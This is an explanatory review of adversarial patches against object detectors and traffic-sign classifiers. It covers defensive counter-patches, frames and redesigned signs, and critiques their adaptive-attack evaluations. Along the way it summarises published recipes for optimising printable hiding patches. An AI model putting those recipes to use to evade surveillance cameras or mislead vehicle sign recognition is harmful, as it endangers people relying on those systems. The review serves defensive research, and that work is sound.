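# Counter-patches against adversarial patches: how a second patch restores detection, and what adaptive attacks do to it

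## Adversarial patches, counter-patches and attackers who know the defence

An adversarial patch is a pattern, confined to one region of a scene or image, that an attacker has optimised so that a computer vision model misses or mislabels an object. The attacker can print it and hold it up to a camera. A counter-patch is a second pattern, which the defender adds to undo the effect of the first or to expose it. The attacker and the defender both optimise their patches by running the model many times, computing how each pixel of the patch changes the output, and adjusting the pixels to bring the output closer to what they want. Counter-patches appeal to defenders because they don't require changes to the model. The main doubt about them is that an attacker who learns of the counter-patch can repeat the optimisation with the counter-patch included in the image.

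*Adversarial Patch* (Brown et al., 2017) introduced printable patches that can make an image classifier output a label the attacker chose, wherever the patch sits in the camera's view. An image classifier gives one label to a whole picture. Attacks soon followed on object detectors, which find and label each object separately. Most work on counter-patches concerns detectors.

### From image to scored boxes

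A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a size, a class and a score. Many experiments on patches use detectors of the YOLO family, which goes back to *You Only Look Once* (2015). The original design divides the image into a grid and predicts a fixed number of boxes for each cell, all in a single pass through the network. Every box has a confidence value, which combines the probability that it contains any object with how well the box fits that object. The network separately predicts the probability of each class (person, car, dog), given that there is an object. Multiplying the confidence value by the probability of "person" gives the score for a person in that box.

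YOLOv2, a later version that attackers have studied closely, predicts five boxes per cell on a grid 32 times coarser than the image, so a picture 416 pixels square yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 boxes, most of them on background. Two steps shorten this list. The software first discards every box whose score falls below a confidence threshold, often between 0.25 and 0.5. It then uses non-maximum suppression to deal with several boxes around the same person. *YOLO26* (2026) describes this algorithm as keeping the highest-scoring box and removing any other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount. Some recent detectors can skip suppression. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), a separate paper on the same model, describes one output path that yields a single box per object and another that still needs suppression.

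A hiding attack aims to keep an object from being detected at all. It succeeds against a person if every box on them scores below the threshold, because the detector discards those boxes before suppression begins. Detectors differ in which score they compare with the threshold. YOLOv2 has an objectness score, its confidence that a box contains some object, while the newer YOLOv8 has none and relies on the class score. An attacker therefore targets whichever score the detector compares with the threshold.

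### How a hiding attack lowers the score

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, set out to make a square of about 40 cm that a person could hold in front of the body to disappear from YOLOv2's output. They froze the detector's weights, treated the pixels of the patch as the only variables, and minimised the loss

L = α·L_nps + β·L_tv + L_obj

The last term, L_obj, is the highest objectness score in the image. Lowering it below the detection threshold hides every object, because all the other scores are then below the threshold too. L_tv, the total variation, is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is low for a smooth pattern and high for a speckled one. L_nps, a non-printability score, is the sum of the distances between each pixel's colour and the nearest colour that a printer can produce. The weights α and β, which Thys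 and colleagues chose by trial, determine how much hiding power is given up for a pattern that prints accurately.

Thys and colleagues started training from random pixels. They ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians to find the people, then pasted the current patch at a fixed position on each person. Each time, before pasting the patch, they rotated it by up to 20 degrees, rescaled it, added noise and changed its brightness and contrast. They then ran the detector again and backpropagated the remaining score to the patch's pixels.

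At a threshold of 0.4, the detector's recall (the share of people it still reported) fell to 26.46% with the best patch. A patch of random noise left it at 87.14%, so covering part of the body explains only a little of the loss. Recall on the clean images is 100% by construction, because Thys and colleagues took the detector's own output on those images as the truth. Patches trained to minimise the class score alone left recall at 77.58%, and those trained to minimise the product of class and objectness left it at 39.31%. One of the product patches came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. The attack tended to fail when the patch was off-centre on the body, and it did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. The printed patch worked on video, but Thys and colleagues gave no success rate.

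Later attacks mostly vary this recipe. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collects thirteen of them for a benchmark and describes them with one general objective, a detection loss averaged over many images plus a weighted smoothness term. Some of the thirteen use generative models to produce patches that look like ordinary pictures.

### Where the defender puts a counter-patch

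A counter-patch usually goes in one of three places, and each asks something different of the defender.

The defender can attach the counter-patch to the physical object before any attack. The defender must control the object and have some idea of which detectors will be run on footage of it, but needs no access to the camera or its software. This suits property such as road signs, but is useless for a surveillance camera pointed at strangers, since a person who wants to hide will not wear the defender's pattern. Like the attacker's patch, the counter-patch also has to work when printed, at a distance and in bad light.

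Another option is for software to add a border around every frame before the detector receives it, as in *Defending Person Detection Against Adversarial Patch Attack by using Universal Defensive Frame* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2022). The defender must control the path from camera to detector, but not the scene. The defender has an advantage because the border reaches the detector with exactly the pixel values the defender chose, while the attacker's patch must be printed and then captured by a camera. However, if the detector has a fixed input size, the picture has to shrink to make room for the border.

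In the third arrangement, software inserts the counter-patch beside a suspected object. Feng, Li and colleagues (2023) observed in *Fight Fire with Fire* that a hiding patch pushes the scores of a person's boxes below the threshold but seldom to zero, and the defence relies on this weakness. A box that scores too low to be reported but high enough to suggest a suppressed object is a candidate box, and the software inserts the counter-patch there. Feng and colleagues use either a "woodpecker", which should bring the missing object back, or a "canary", a fake object that should vanish if an adversarial patch is nearby. The defender needs access to the detector's input and low-scoring boxes, and time to run the network once more.

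### Who moves last

Let s(x, d, p) stand for the highest score the detector gives to an object in image x when both the counter-patch d and the adversarial patch p are present. The defender has to fix d first, because it must already be on the object or in the software when the attacker arrives. An adaptive attacker then looks for

p* = the patch p that minimises s(x, d, p), with d held in place

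A static attacker ignores d and minimises the score of the undefended detector. An evaluation against static attacks then adds d to the attacked scene and measures how much detection recovers. This can overstate the defence's worst-case performance but cannot understate it, because by definition no permitted patch, including one optimised without d, gives a lower score against the defended detector than p*.

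A failed adaptive attack is weaker evidence for a defence than it seems, because there may be a better patch that the optimiser didn't find. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. They count an attack as adaptive only if the attacker builds it after the defence has been completely specified and is restricted only by the stated threat model (what the attacker may know and change). If the defender then adjusts d, the result is a new defence that needs a new attack.

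Designers have a poor record of testing their own defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one machine learning conference, all claimed to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient, which attackers use to work out which way to change each pixel. The researchers broke six of those seven completely and one partially. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen newer defences. Nearly all designers were running adaptive attacks by then, but the researchers still reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences below what their designers had claimed. Designers had often reused an attack that broke another defence without adapting it to their own.

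Those defences mostly protected classifiers against faint changes spread over the whole input, so their failure rates do not apply to counter-patches, although the reason for distrust does. Zheng and colleagues report that adaptive attacks substantially bypass existing patch defences for detectors, and that defences with complex or random components resist them relatively well. The eleven defences they studied include certified methods and methods that locate and erase patches, but no counter-patches.

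### Attacking an average: expectation over transformation

A patch optimised for one exact picture tends to stop working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this with expectation over transformation, or EOT. The attacker chooses a range T of random changes (rotations, lighting, camera noise) and minimises the average score over that range:

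p* = the patch p that minimises E[s(x, d, t(p))], with t drawn at random from T

In practice, the attacker samples a few transformations at each step, computes the gradient for each, and adjusts the patch along the average gradient. The group used this method to print a model turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from varied viewpoints. Making an attack robust to a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object.

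EOT also works against a defender who randomises. If the software picks d at random from a known set for each image, the attacker cannot predict the pick but can treat it as one more transformation and minimise the average over the whole set. One of the defences in the 2018 study randomly resized and padded each image before classification. Its designers had called an attack over the full range of random choices computationally impossible and reported 32.8% accuracy against their strongest attack, but EOT reduced the accuracy to zero.

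Counter-patches could fare better than random padding. Even when the average score is low, a few choices of d may still reveal the object, which is a risk for an attacker who gets only one attempt. A single p also has to work against every d in the set, and such a patch may not exist at a size anyone could carry.

The attacker also faces a technical obstacle, because choosing a candidate box and pasting something beside it involves hard cut-offs, which have no usable gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner handle such steps by running the real defence to compute the output and substituting a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. If an adaptive attack on an inserted counter-patch fails, the reason may be that the attacker did not handle this step properly.

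### What the reported numbers measure

Papers on counter-patches report results in metrics that cannot be converted into one another. Average precision (AP) suits a defence that tries to restore detection. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, and AP summarises this trade-off as a number from 0 to 100. Comparing AP on clean images, attacked images, and attacked images with the counter-patch shows how much of the lost AP the counter-patch restores.

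A defence that raises an alarm needs a different measure, usually the F1 score. This is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R), calculated here from whether each image is flagged as attacked. If half of the test images are attacked, an alarm that goes off every time has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, so a score of 0.7 is barely better than flagging every image.

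For adaptive attacks, Feng and colleagues count the images for which the attacker found a patch that hides the object without triggering the detection method. This is the most direct of the three measures, but it depends most on the attacker's effort, since a count of zero may reflect either a strong defence or an optimiser that got stuck.

### A toy example

The numbers below are invented. For each box, a network produces an unbounded number, the logit z, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, the threshold used here.

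| What is in the picture | Logit | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 2 | 0.88 | detected |
| The person with an adversarial patch (−4) | −2 | 0.12 | missed |
| The same, with a counter-patch (+3) | 1 | 0.73 | detected |
| The counter-patch, with the adversarial patch re-optimised (−5.5) | −0.5 | 0.38 | missed |

Someone running a static test would stop at the third row and report success. But the counter-patch has only raised the reduction an attacker needs in order to hide, from more than 2 to more than 5. The first patch achieved a reduction of 4, which was comfortably enough to hide without the counter-patch, the task it was optimised for.

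Lowering the threshold has a similar effect. At 0.25 (a logit of about −1.1), the detector would also report the person in the last row. At 0.1, it would report the person in the second row without any counter-patch, along with a good deal of background that scores above 0.1. A counter-patch therefore has to recover more true detections than a lower threshold would at the same rate of false detections.

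In a real network the two patterns interact, which is the most important thing the sums leave out. The table treats the counter-patch as worth +3 whatever the attacker does, but in a network both patterns pass through the same layers and the effect of each depends on the other. An attacker who optimises with d in place may not need a stronger patch if some arrangement of pixels reduces d's contribution from 3 to 0. Interaction can also help the defender, when d disrupts the features that hide a person.

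The attacker also cannot set the strength of a patch at will, because it depends on the patch's area, the colours a printer can reproduce and the viewing conditions. Zheng and colleagues filmed printed patches and found that AP recovered from about 60 to 85 as the distance grew to nine metres, with no change to the detector. Area can matter even more. When Feng and colleagues tried to push the scores of hidden objects in 40 images below 0.05, low enough to remove the candidate boxes too, the average patch had to grow from 11,275 to 53,913 pixels, slightly more than the area of the object it was hiding.

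## Patches fixed to the object in advance: the case of traffic signs

A road authority decides what to print on its signs, so it can add a counter-patch before any attack. This approach grew out of work on objects that machines recognise easily. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) looked for the change δ to an image x that minimises L(x + δ, y), the network's loss (a measure of its error) when the correct label is y. An attacker usually tries to maximise this loss.

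They made one patch for each class. At each step they drew a picture from the training set, pasted on the patch for its class at a random position and angle, ran a classifier with frozen weights, and adjusted the patch's pixels to reduce the loss. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a patch one twentieth the size of the picture raised a standard classifier's accuracy by 26.3%. They also degraded the patched pictures in 15 ways. On these, a patch of the same size raised accuracy by 31.7 percentage points on average, although they had used no degraded pictures in training.

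Whoever attaches such a patch must already know the correct label. That would be cheating in an ordinary recognition test, but a sign-maker does know what each sign means. More seriously, these tests measured how well the patches handled bad weather and poor image quality, not an attacker who would adapt to them. In a flight simulator, for example, a drone landed more reliably in heavy weather when the landing pad had an optimised surface.

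### A border that carries the class

In *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022) aimed to protect sign recognition from attackers as well as weather. Their counter-patch is a border that covers at most a fifth of the image and leaves the face of the sign visible. They use a two-stage process to make a different border for each class of sign.

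The first stage produces what they call a patch prior. They start with a blank frame with nothing inside it, feed it to a classifier (VGG-19), and adjust the frame's pixels to minimise

L_p = −log P(k)

where P(k) is the probability that the classifier assigns to class k. If the classifier gives the frame a 1% chance of being a stop sign, the loss is 4.6, and at 99% it is 0.01. This stage uses no photographs of signs at all. It ends with a frame that the classifier takes for a stop sign even though there is no sign in it.

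In the second stage, Wang and colleagues adapt the frame to four other classifiers: VGG-16, ResNet-50, ShuffleNet-V2 and MobileNet-V3. They give each classifier its own copy of the frame, place that copy around clean pictures of the class, and adjust it to raise the classifier's probability for the right answer. The four copies drift apart, because each suits one network. Wang and colleagues then fit a single shared frame d to all four copies by minimising

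L_c = ¼ · Σ ‖G(x ⊕ d) − G(x ⊕ d_i)‖², summed over the four classifiers i

Here x ⊕ d is picture x with the frame around it, and d_i is the copy tuned to classifier i. G is the Gram matrix, a table with one entry for every pair of pixels. Each entry is the product of the two pixels' red values, plus the same products for green and blue. The loss therefore compares how pixels relate across the whole picture, including pairs with one pixel in the frame and one in the sign. The shared frame becomes the starting point for the next round. Wang and colleagues expect it to transfer to other networks because they think different networks rely on similar overall patterns when they recognise a class correctly.

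Both stages seem to matter when the border is trained on four networks. Against adversarial patches, a border trained only to raise the classifiers' probabilities gave 46.45% accuracy. Starting from the prior raised this to 59.02%, and adding the Gram-matrix loss raised it to 68.81%. With only one network to train on, the Gram-matrix loss had a much smaller effect. Without the prior, it changed accuracy against adversarial patches on the three other networks by less than two points.

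All of these results concern classification, so the experiments include nothing like a hiding attack. Wang and colleagues leave detection to future work. A year later, Si, Li and colleagues applied the idea to detection in *Angelic Patches for Improving Third-Party Object Detector Performance* (2023), using a patch meant to help a detector that somebody else runs. A patch has to do more for a detector than for a classifier, because a strong hint about the class doesn't help if the box still scores below the threshold.

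### Results on small pictures and printed signs

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Wang and colleagues disturbed the pictures with adversarial patches of the printable kind that Brown and colleagues introduced, with an attack that imitates a laser beam falling across the object ("adversarial light"), and with 16 corruptions such as fog and rain, each at five strengths. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with a border trained on all four networks.

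| Pictures | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ShuffleNet-V2 | MobileNet-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 92.7 → 99.3 | 94.7 → 98.8 | 93.7 → 99.0 | 92.3 → 99.7 |
| Corruptions | 54.7 → 91.0 | 51.5 → 76.0 | 52.0 → 83.3 | 49.7 → 87.4 |
| Adversarial light | 80.4 → 97.3 | 85.7 → 96.0 | 78.9 → 96.1 | 84.1 → 98.7 |
| Adversarial patch | 20.0 → 40.8 | 53.5 → 70.8 | 43.8 → 67.7 | 46.8 → 64.8 |

(Another table in the paper swaps the ShuffleNet and MobileNet baselines in the first two rows, a difference of at most 2.3 points.)

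The border greatly reduces errors caused by corruptions and light. The most errors remain with adversarial patches, where the networks still mislabel between 29% and 59% of the pictures. In the top row, the networks do better with the border than they did on clean pictures without it, probably because the border itself indicates the object's class. Wang and colleagues argue that the border makes a network use more of the image, and they show heat maps in which the network's attention spreads out when the border is added. But they drew those maps only for pictures whose label the border had corrected. The paper reports no test in which the border belongs to one class and the object to another, which would show how much the networks rely on the border alone.

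Borders trained on a single network kept that network's accuracy against adversarial patches between 75% and 93%. When the paper tested these borders on the other three networks, accuracy was lower than with no border in 46 of 48 results. For example, a border trained on ResNet-50 cut VGG-16's accuracy on undisturbed pictures from 92.7% to 72.4%.

The border was trained on all four networks in the table above, so the table gives little evidence of how well it would work on others. The paper states that borders trained on more networks also do better on unseen ones, but gives the details only in its supplement. This may be the most important result for a road authority, because its signs have to work with every manufacturer's network, including those developed after the signs go up.

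For the printed tests, Wang and colleagues used borders based on GTSRB, a German dataset of traffic signs. They fixed them to three real signs on a campus: a speed limit of 20, a no-entry sign, and a "straight or left" sign. They photographed each sign nine times per condition, from three distances and three angles. With an adversarial patch stuck to the sign, a ResNet classifier named it correctly in 8 of 27 photographs without the border and in 17 of 27 with it. The border also raised the number of correct answers from 16 to 19 on undisturbed signs, from 14 to 20 with snow, and from 13 to 19 with changed brightness. They did not test the laser attack with the printed borders.

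The paper gives an average improvement of 26.86% for these tests. That figure matches the border's lead over an unadversarial patch, which did slightly worse than a bare sign. Compared with a bare sign, the gain is 24 photographs out of 108, or about 22 percentage points. The samples are small, the greatest distance was one metre, and the classifier misclassified 11 of the 27 photographs of unattacked signs. The tests show that the border still works when printed, but they are weak evidence of how well a moving car would recognise signs.

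### Did the attacker know about the border?

The attacks in Wang and colleagues' paper appear to be static, since neither the published paper nor the version submitted for peer review describes an adversarial patch or a laser beam optimised with the defensive border already in place. They define a defensive patch as a d for which F(x) = F(x′ ⊕ d), where F is the classifier, x the clean picture and x′ the same picture after the disturbance. The disturbance is therefore applied first, and the border is added on top of the result.

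The order in which the patches are applied may also make the border look more effective than it would be on a real sign. In the formula, the border is added after the adversarial patch and overwrites any part of it that lies in the border's area. On a street, the attacker's sticker goes on last and covers whatever is underneath. The paper doesn't give the position of the adversarial patches in the CIFAR-10 pictures, so it is hard to know whether the order affected the results.

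The accuracy measured against adversarial patches is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against the best adaptive attack of the same size. Accuracy against that attack could be much lower, and these experiments give no way to estimate by how much.

A defence can improve accuracy in a static test and still fail against an attack optimised to defeat it. Wang and colleagues tested random resizing and padding as a baseline, and it improved accuracy against adversarial patches on CIFAR-10 by 6 to 13 points. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already reduced the same defence's accuracy to zero with an adaptive attack, although the comparison isn't exact because their attack used faint changes to the whole image.

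In one experiment, Wang and colleagues did run an optimiser against the defended picture. They changed each of 500 CIFAR-10 images step by step until ResNet-50 mislabelled it, and counted the steps with and without the border. The border raised the typical count, which is some evidence that it moves a picture further from the point at which the label flips. But the count measures how long an attack takes to succeed, and an attacker who prepares a sticker at home has time to run the extra steps. Wang and colleagues also don't report how often a printable patch of limited size would succeed.

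### Redesigning the whole sign

A sign-maker who can add a border can also change the sign itself. In *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks*, Shua, David and Sharif (2024) changed the pictograms and colours of seven German signs and retrained the network to match. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they included the attacker in the design process.

For each sign, they first compared the original pictogram with five alternatives and kept the one that held up best under attack. They then optimised its colours over repeated rounds, using 400 rounds for sticker attacks. In each round, they attacked the current signs and network, trained the network on the attacked pictures for a quarter of a pass through the data, and shifted each pictogram's colour in the direction that lowered the loss on those pictures.

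The test attacks were adaptive. The attacker knew the new signs and the retrained network, and could place four square stickers together covering about 5% of the image. The attack searched exhaustively for the most damaging positions, then optimised the stickers' colours. A ResNet classifier trained on the new signs identified 83.86% of the attacked signs correctly, compared with 67.53% for one given the same kind of training on ordinary signs. For MobileNet, the figures were 69.86% and 45.28%. Accuracy on unattacked signs also improved slightly.

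This is better evidence than any of the border results, because the attacker acted after the defence was fixed. It also gives a more modest estimate of how much changing an object's appearance can help. Retraining on attacked pictures supplied much of the protection, the redesign added 16 points for ResNet, and the stickers still fooled the network about one time in six. Giving the seven pictograms random colours or seven strongly contrasting ones worked less well than optimising them, so the gain doesn't come merely from bright, distinct colours. People could still read the signs. In an online study with 108 participants, those who saw the signs optimised against stickers got 93% right, compared with 94% for ordinary signs, a difference that was not statistically significant.

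Shua and colleagues ran these attacks only on digital images. They argue that printing would make the stickers less effective, so their figures are a lower bound on real accuracy. That is reasonable for this attack, but a better search might find more effective stickers. They compared several attacks and reported results against the strongest, which reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it. Their design covers only seven of at least 43 classes, and they say it isn't ready for use on roads.

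This method requires retraining the network, whereas a pure counter-patch is meant to help a network without changing it. The burden may be smaller than it looks, because networks trained from scratch on the finished design came within 1.66 points, under sticker attacks, of the network used in the design loop. A road authority could therefore publish the new standard and let each manufacturer do its own training.

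*RED* (Yang, 2024) spreads the class information over the entire sign by making the background a grid of coloured squares, with different colours for each class. The software makes many copies of a picture, blanks out all but a different small region of each, classifies every copy, and takes a majority vote. A sticker can corrupt only the copies in which it is visible, and the grid is meant to make the others recognisable from the small region that remains. With 13% of the picture visible, a classifier recognised 50% of ordinary American signs and 96% of signs with a 3 × 3 grid.

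With a patch covering 30% of the picture, accuracy was 95% on redesigned American signs, compared with 63% for masking and voting on ordinary signs. Yang also printed redesigned signs, photographed each about 50 times in varied places and weather, and found similar accuracy. One adaptive attack split the patch into several small pieces so that it would be visible in more of the masked copies, but accuracy stayed between 93% and 99%.

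There is reason to doubt that these attacks were strong. On ordinary German signs, the masking defence scored 84% on clean pictures but 91% on pictures with a patch covering a tenth of their area. Unless the two sets of pictures differed, the attack cannot have been optimised properly against the masking and the vote. The near-perfect scores for the redesigned signs were measured against the same family of attacks. Splitting the patch adapts its shape to the defence, but the paper does not describe optimising the colours through the whole procedure, as an adaptive attacker would.

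### Study it, cover it, copy it

The defender must own the object, which rules out pedestrians, wild animals and plants, as Yang points out. Road signs suit the method unusually well because one authority specifies them and they stay in place. But these properties also help an attacker, because the pattern is public, every sign of a class carries the same one, and changing it means replacing the signs. Anyone can photograph a border and spend months optimising a patch against it, at least on networks they have access to. A patch that works on one stop sign then has a fair chance of working on others.

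Covering the border may be easier still, since anyone who can put a sticker on the face of a sign can probably reach its edge. Wang and colleagues tried borders of different shapes and found little difference, but they report no results for a partly covered border. If a network depends on the border, a sticker covering part of it might do more harm than the same sticker on an ordinary sign.

I worry that an attacker could copy a border without any optimisation, by photographing it on one kind of sign, printing it, and fixing it around another. The first stage of Wang and colleagues' method trains the border to be recognised as its class with no sign inside, so a copied border is a ready-made adversarial patch. The sticker attack that Shua and colleagues used covers part of this risk, because it can use any colours, including those of other signs, though only over 5% of the image.

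Attackers can also use materials that digital tests leave out. *The Fluorescent Veil* (Yuan et al., 2025) describes an attack that treats signs with fluorescent material visible only under invisible ultraviolet light, so an inspector who checks a sign by day could miss it. The attack succeeded in 98.31% of trials in low light, and in 96.72% against five popular defences.

Results on single images may not predict what a car would do, for attacks and defences alike. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *REAP*, built a benchmark of over 14,000 road signs because simple digital tests can mislead by ignoring the sign's angle, the patch's position on it and the lighting. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, examined commercial systems and traced part of the gap between published and actual attack success to "spatial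 memorization", a common design in which the system stores detected signs by location. A border that restores detection in a few more frames might make no difference to such a system, or might provide the one correct detection it needs.

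## A trained frame around the image

Yu and colleagues' universal defensive frame is a fixed pattern, 80 pixels wide, that software places around every image on its way to the detector. Anyone who can reach a road sign can cover its border, but an attacker can't reach this frame because it is added after the camera has taken the picture. Its task is harder than that of a sign's border, because the pattern is the same for every image and so can't carry any information about who is in the picture. It has to make the detector less sensitive to adversarial patches wherever they appear.

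A pattern at the edge of the image can affect the detection of a person in the middle because each score in the detector's output depends on a large part of the image, extending well beyond the box. Yu and colleagues illustrate the effect with maps of YOLOv2's objectness scores, all from cases in which the frame worked. The scores are high around people in a clean picture, drop when those people carry patches, and rise again when the frame is added, even if the picture contains several patched people of different sizes.

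### Training a frame and a patch against each other

A frame optimised against one finished patch might counter only that patch. Yu and colleagues therefore optimise two patterns in turn and leave the detector's weights alone. The "threatening patch" t stands in for the attacker, and the "shielding frame" s becomes the defensive frame when training ends. Both start as random noise. Let x ⊕ t ⊕ s be image x with the patch on each person and the frame around the outside. They adjust the patch to minimise

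L_UTP = the average of max(S(x ⊕ t ⊕ s), 0)

where S stands for the detector's objectness scores and the average runs over a set of 16 images. This is much like the hiding attack of Thys and colleagues, except that the frame is already in the picture. They adjust the frame to minimise

L_USF = the average of ‖f(x ⊕ t ⊕ s) − f(x)‖

where f is the detector's complete output (objectness scores, class scores and box coordinates) and the double bars measure the distance between two outputs. The frame's target is whatever the detector reported on the clean, unframed image. If the detector missed someone there, the loss gives the frame no credit for finding them.

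The training alternates between the two:

1. Hold the frame still and take ten gradient steps on the patch for each image in the set, to lower L_UTP.
2. Hold the patch still and take ten steps on the frame for each image, to lower L_USF. Repeat this step until L_USF is below 0.4.
3. Go on to the next set, and stop after 15 passes through the training images.

The whole procedure took five hours on one consumer graphics card.

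Each round trains the frame last and ends once the frame meets its target against the current patch. After the final round, no patch is optimised against the finished frame, which is what a real attacker would do. The loss also has no term for framed pictures without a patch, so it doesn't directly reward the frame for leaving clean pictures alone, though in practice the frame does them little harm.

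Training the frame for more than 15 passes through the training images barely strengthens it. Against the attack of Thys and colleagues on YOLOv2, AP rose from 36.41 after one pass to 51.96 after 15, but only to 51.99 after 50. Neither taking 15 steps per image instead of ten nor tightening the target from 0.4 to 0.2 made a difference. AP seems to level off at about 52, and this limit must come from the loss, the detector, or how much a border can do at all.

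### Static attacks: about half the lost AP comes back

Yu and colleagues tested the frame on INRIA, a standard set of pedestrian photographs, against three attacks. Adv-Patch comes from Thys and colleagues. The other two come from work on patches for clothing. Adv-Cloak is designed to fool several detectors at once, and Adv-T-Shirt accounts for how fabric deforms. The table gives AP for people, with the adaptive test in the last column.

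| Detector and attack | No frame | Frame, static patch | Frame, adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, no attack | 89.63 | 88.92 | – |
| YOLOv2, Adv-Patch | 18.80 | 51.96 | 44.49 |
| YOLOv2, Adv-Cloak | 14.81 | 43.55 | 41.22 |
| YOLOv2, Adv-T-Shirt | 24.32 | 47.22 | 44.71 |
| Faster R-CNN, no attack | 89.32 | 89.00 | – |
| Faster R-CNN, Adv-Patch | 49.21 | 69.32 | 59.41 |
| Faster R-CNN, Adv-Cloak | 38.50 | 65.52 | 55.23 |
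| Faster R-CNN, Adv-T-Shirt | 40.27 | 63.30 | 54.82 |

The frame restores only part of the lost detection performance, even when the attacker doesn't know about it. Adv-Patch lowers YOLOv2's AP by about 71 points, and the frame restores 33 of them, or 47%. Yu and colleagues repeated the tests on their own footage of security entrances, where Adv-Patch cut YOLOv2's AP from 97.58 to 1.90 and the frame raised it to 51.05. Across both datasets, both detectors and all three attacks, the frame recovers between 35% and 53% of the lost AP. Even with the frame, someone carrying a patch is much more likely to go undetected than someone without one.

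Static tests by Feng and colleagues suggest much the same. They used the frame as an alarm, and it had an F1 score of 0.519 on digital Adv-Patch images for YOLOv2. That would mean it caught about 37% of the attacks, if there were equal numbers of attacked and clean images and the false alarm rate was the 6.5% they report for Adv-Patch across detectors. The frame did better on photographs of printed patches, with an F1 of 0.809.

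If the AP calculation excludes boxes that score below the detection threshold of 0.5, lowering the threshold might have recovered some of the lost AP without a frame. Yu and colleagues don't report AP at a lower threshold.

The frame lowers AP on clean INRIA images by only 0.71 points for YOLOv2 and 0.32 for Faster R-CNN, though by 1.6 to 2.6 points for four detectors designed specifically for pedestrians. It also adds little processing time, which rises from 23.1 to 28.3 milliseconds per image on YOLOv2 and from 70.0 to 83.1 on Faster R-CNN. In tests on Faster R-CNN, AP under attack improved as the frame widened from 40 to 80 pixels, then barely changed up to 120.

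The frame reduces detection on clean images only slightly, which is surprising given how much of the input it can fill. Adding 80 pixels to each side of a 416-by-416 picture makes it 576 by 576, and the software must then shrink it back to 416 by 416 for YOLOv2. The original picture then has 72% of its former width, and the frame fills almost half of the input. The frame's true share may be lower, because Yu and colleagues don't give the size of the pictures when they add the frame.

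### The designers' adaptive test

To test an attacker who knows the defence, Yu and colleagues froze the finished frame, added it to the test images, and then optimised new patches on those images. This is the right order, and training on the test images favours the attacker. Against Adv-Patch, YOLOv2's AP fell from 51.96 to 44.49, though another table in the paper gives 44.71 for the same test. Across both datasets, adaptive patches lowered AP by 2 to 12 points more than static ones did.

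That loss is small or large depending on the baseline. On YOLOv2, the frame still restores 36% of the AP that Adv-Patch removes, but on Faster R-CNN, the adaptive version of the same attack halves the frame's benefit, from 20 points to 10.

The frame did better than two other defences under adaptive attack. Local gradient smoothing, which suppresses regions where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, left YOLOv2 with an AP of 30.32 against Adv-Patch. Feature norm clipping, which caps unusually strong signals inside the network, left it with 38.59. Adding a frame also helped a Faster R-CNN that Yu and colleagues had retrained on patched images, raising its AP under adaptive attack from 54.21 to 63.51.

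It is much less clear how thoroughly the adaptive attack was optimised. Yu and colleagues mostly kept the settings of the original attacks, but they don't state how many steps the adaptive attack ran for or whether they restarted it from different starting points. They varied the number of steps used to train the frame and showed that the result levelled off, but they report no similar test for the attack. The AP of 44.49 may therefore reflect the frame's robustness, or a longer attack might have lowered it further.

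### What the second derivative shows

An appendix to the paper offers a theoretical reason to expect the frame to withstand adaptive attacks. During training, the frame is the sum of its past updates, and those updates depend on the picture and the patch in it. A small change to the patch therefore affects the detector's output directly and also indirectly, by changing the frame. Let x′ be the patched picture, x″ the same picture with the frame, and L the loss. The chain rule gives

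dL/dx′ = dL/dx″ · (1 + C)

where C is a sum of second derivatives, one for each update of the frame, and represents the indirect effect. Yu and colleagues measured both parts for between 1 and 100 updates. The first stayed between 0.31 and 0.34, while C never reached 0.0001, so they drop C. They take the simplified equation as a sign that the training can reach a balance. They then treat an adaptive attacker's patch as another threatening patch, and reason that it faces a frame already in balance with such patches.

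The argument doesn't support the conclusion, because the attack happens after training, when the frame is constant. Changing the patch doesn't change the frame, so C is exactly zero, whatever its value was during training. The attacker can then get the full gradient from one backward pass through the detector with the frame in the picture. Dropping C therefore shows only that the attacker's gradient is accurate and takes little compute. The appendix doesn't address how far the score falls when the attacker follows that gradient.

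For example, suppose the detector's score is (p + d)², where the defender picks d and the attacker picks p. With d = 0, the lowest score is at p = 0. With d = 3, it is at p = −3, and an attacker using gradient descent finds it just as easily. The constant d helps the defender only if something stops p from reaching −3. A real patch is constrained by physical limits such as its area and the printer's colours. Any robustness the frame has must come from those limits, which the appendix doesn't analyse.

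A small C doesn't show that the training settles down, either. For example, two players might take turns changing s and t, one to raise the product 0.0001·s·t and the other to lower it. The second derivative is tiny, but if each player follows the slope, they circle the balance point at (0, 0) and never reach it. The frame and the patch don't even have opposite losses, although the paper calls their contest a zero-sum game. The patch's loss involves only objectness scores, while the frame's loss covers the detector's whole output.

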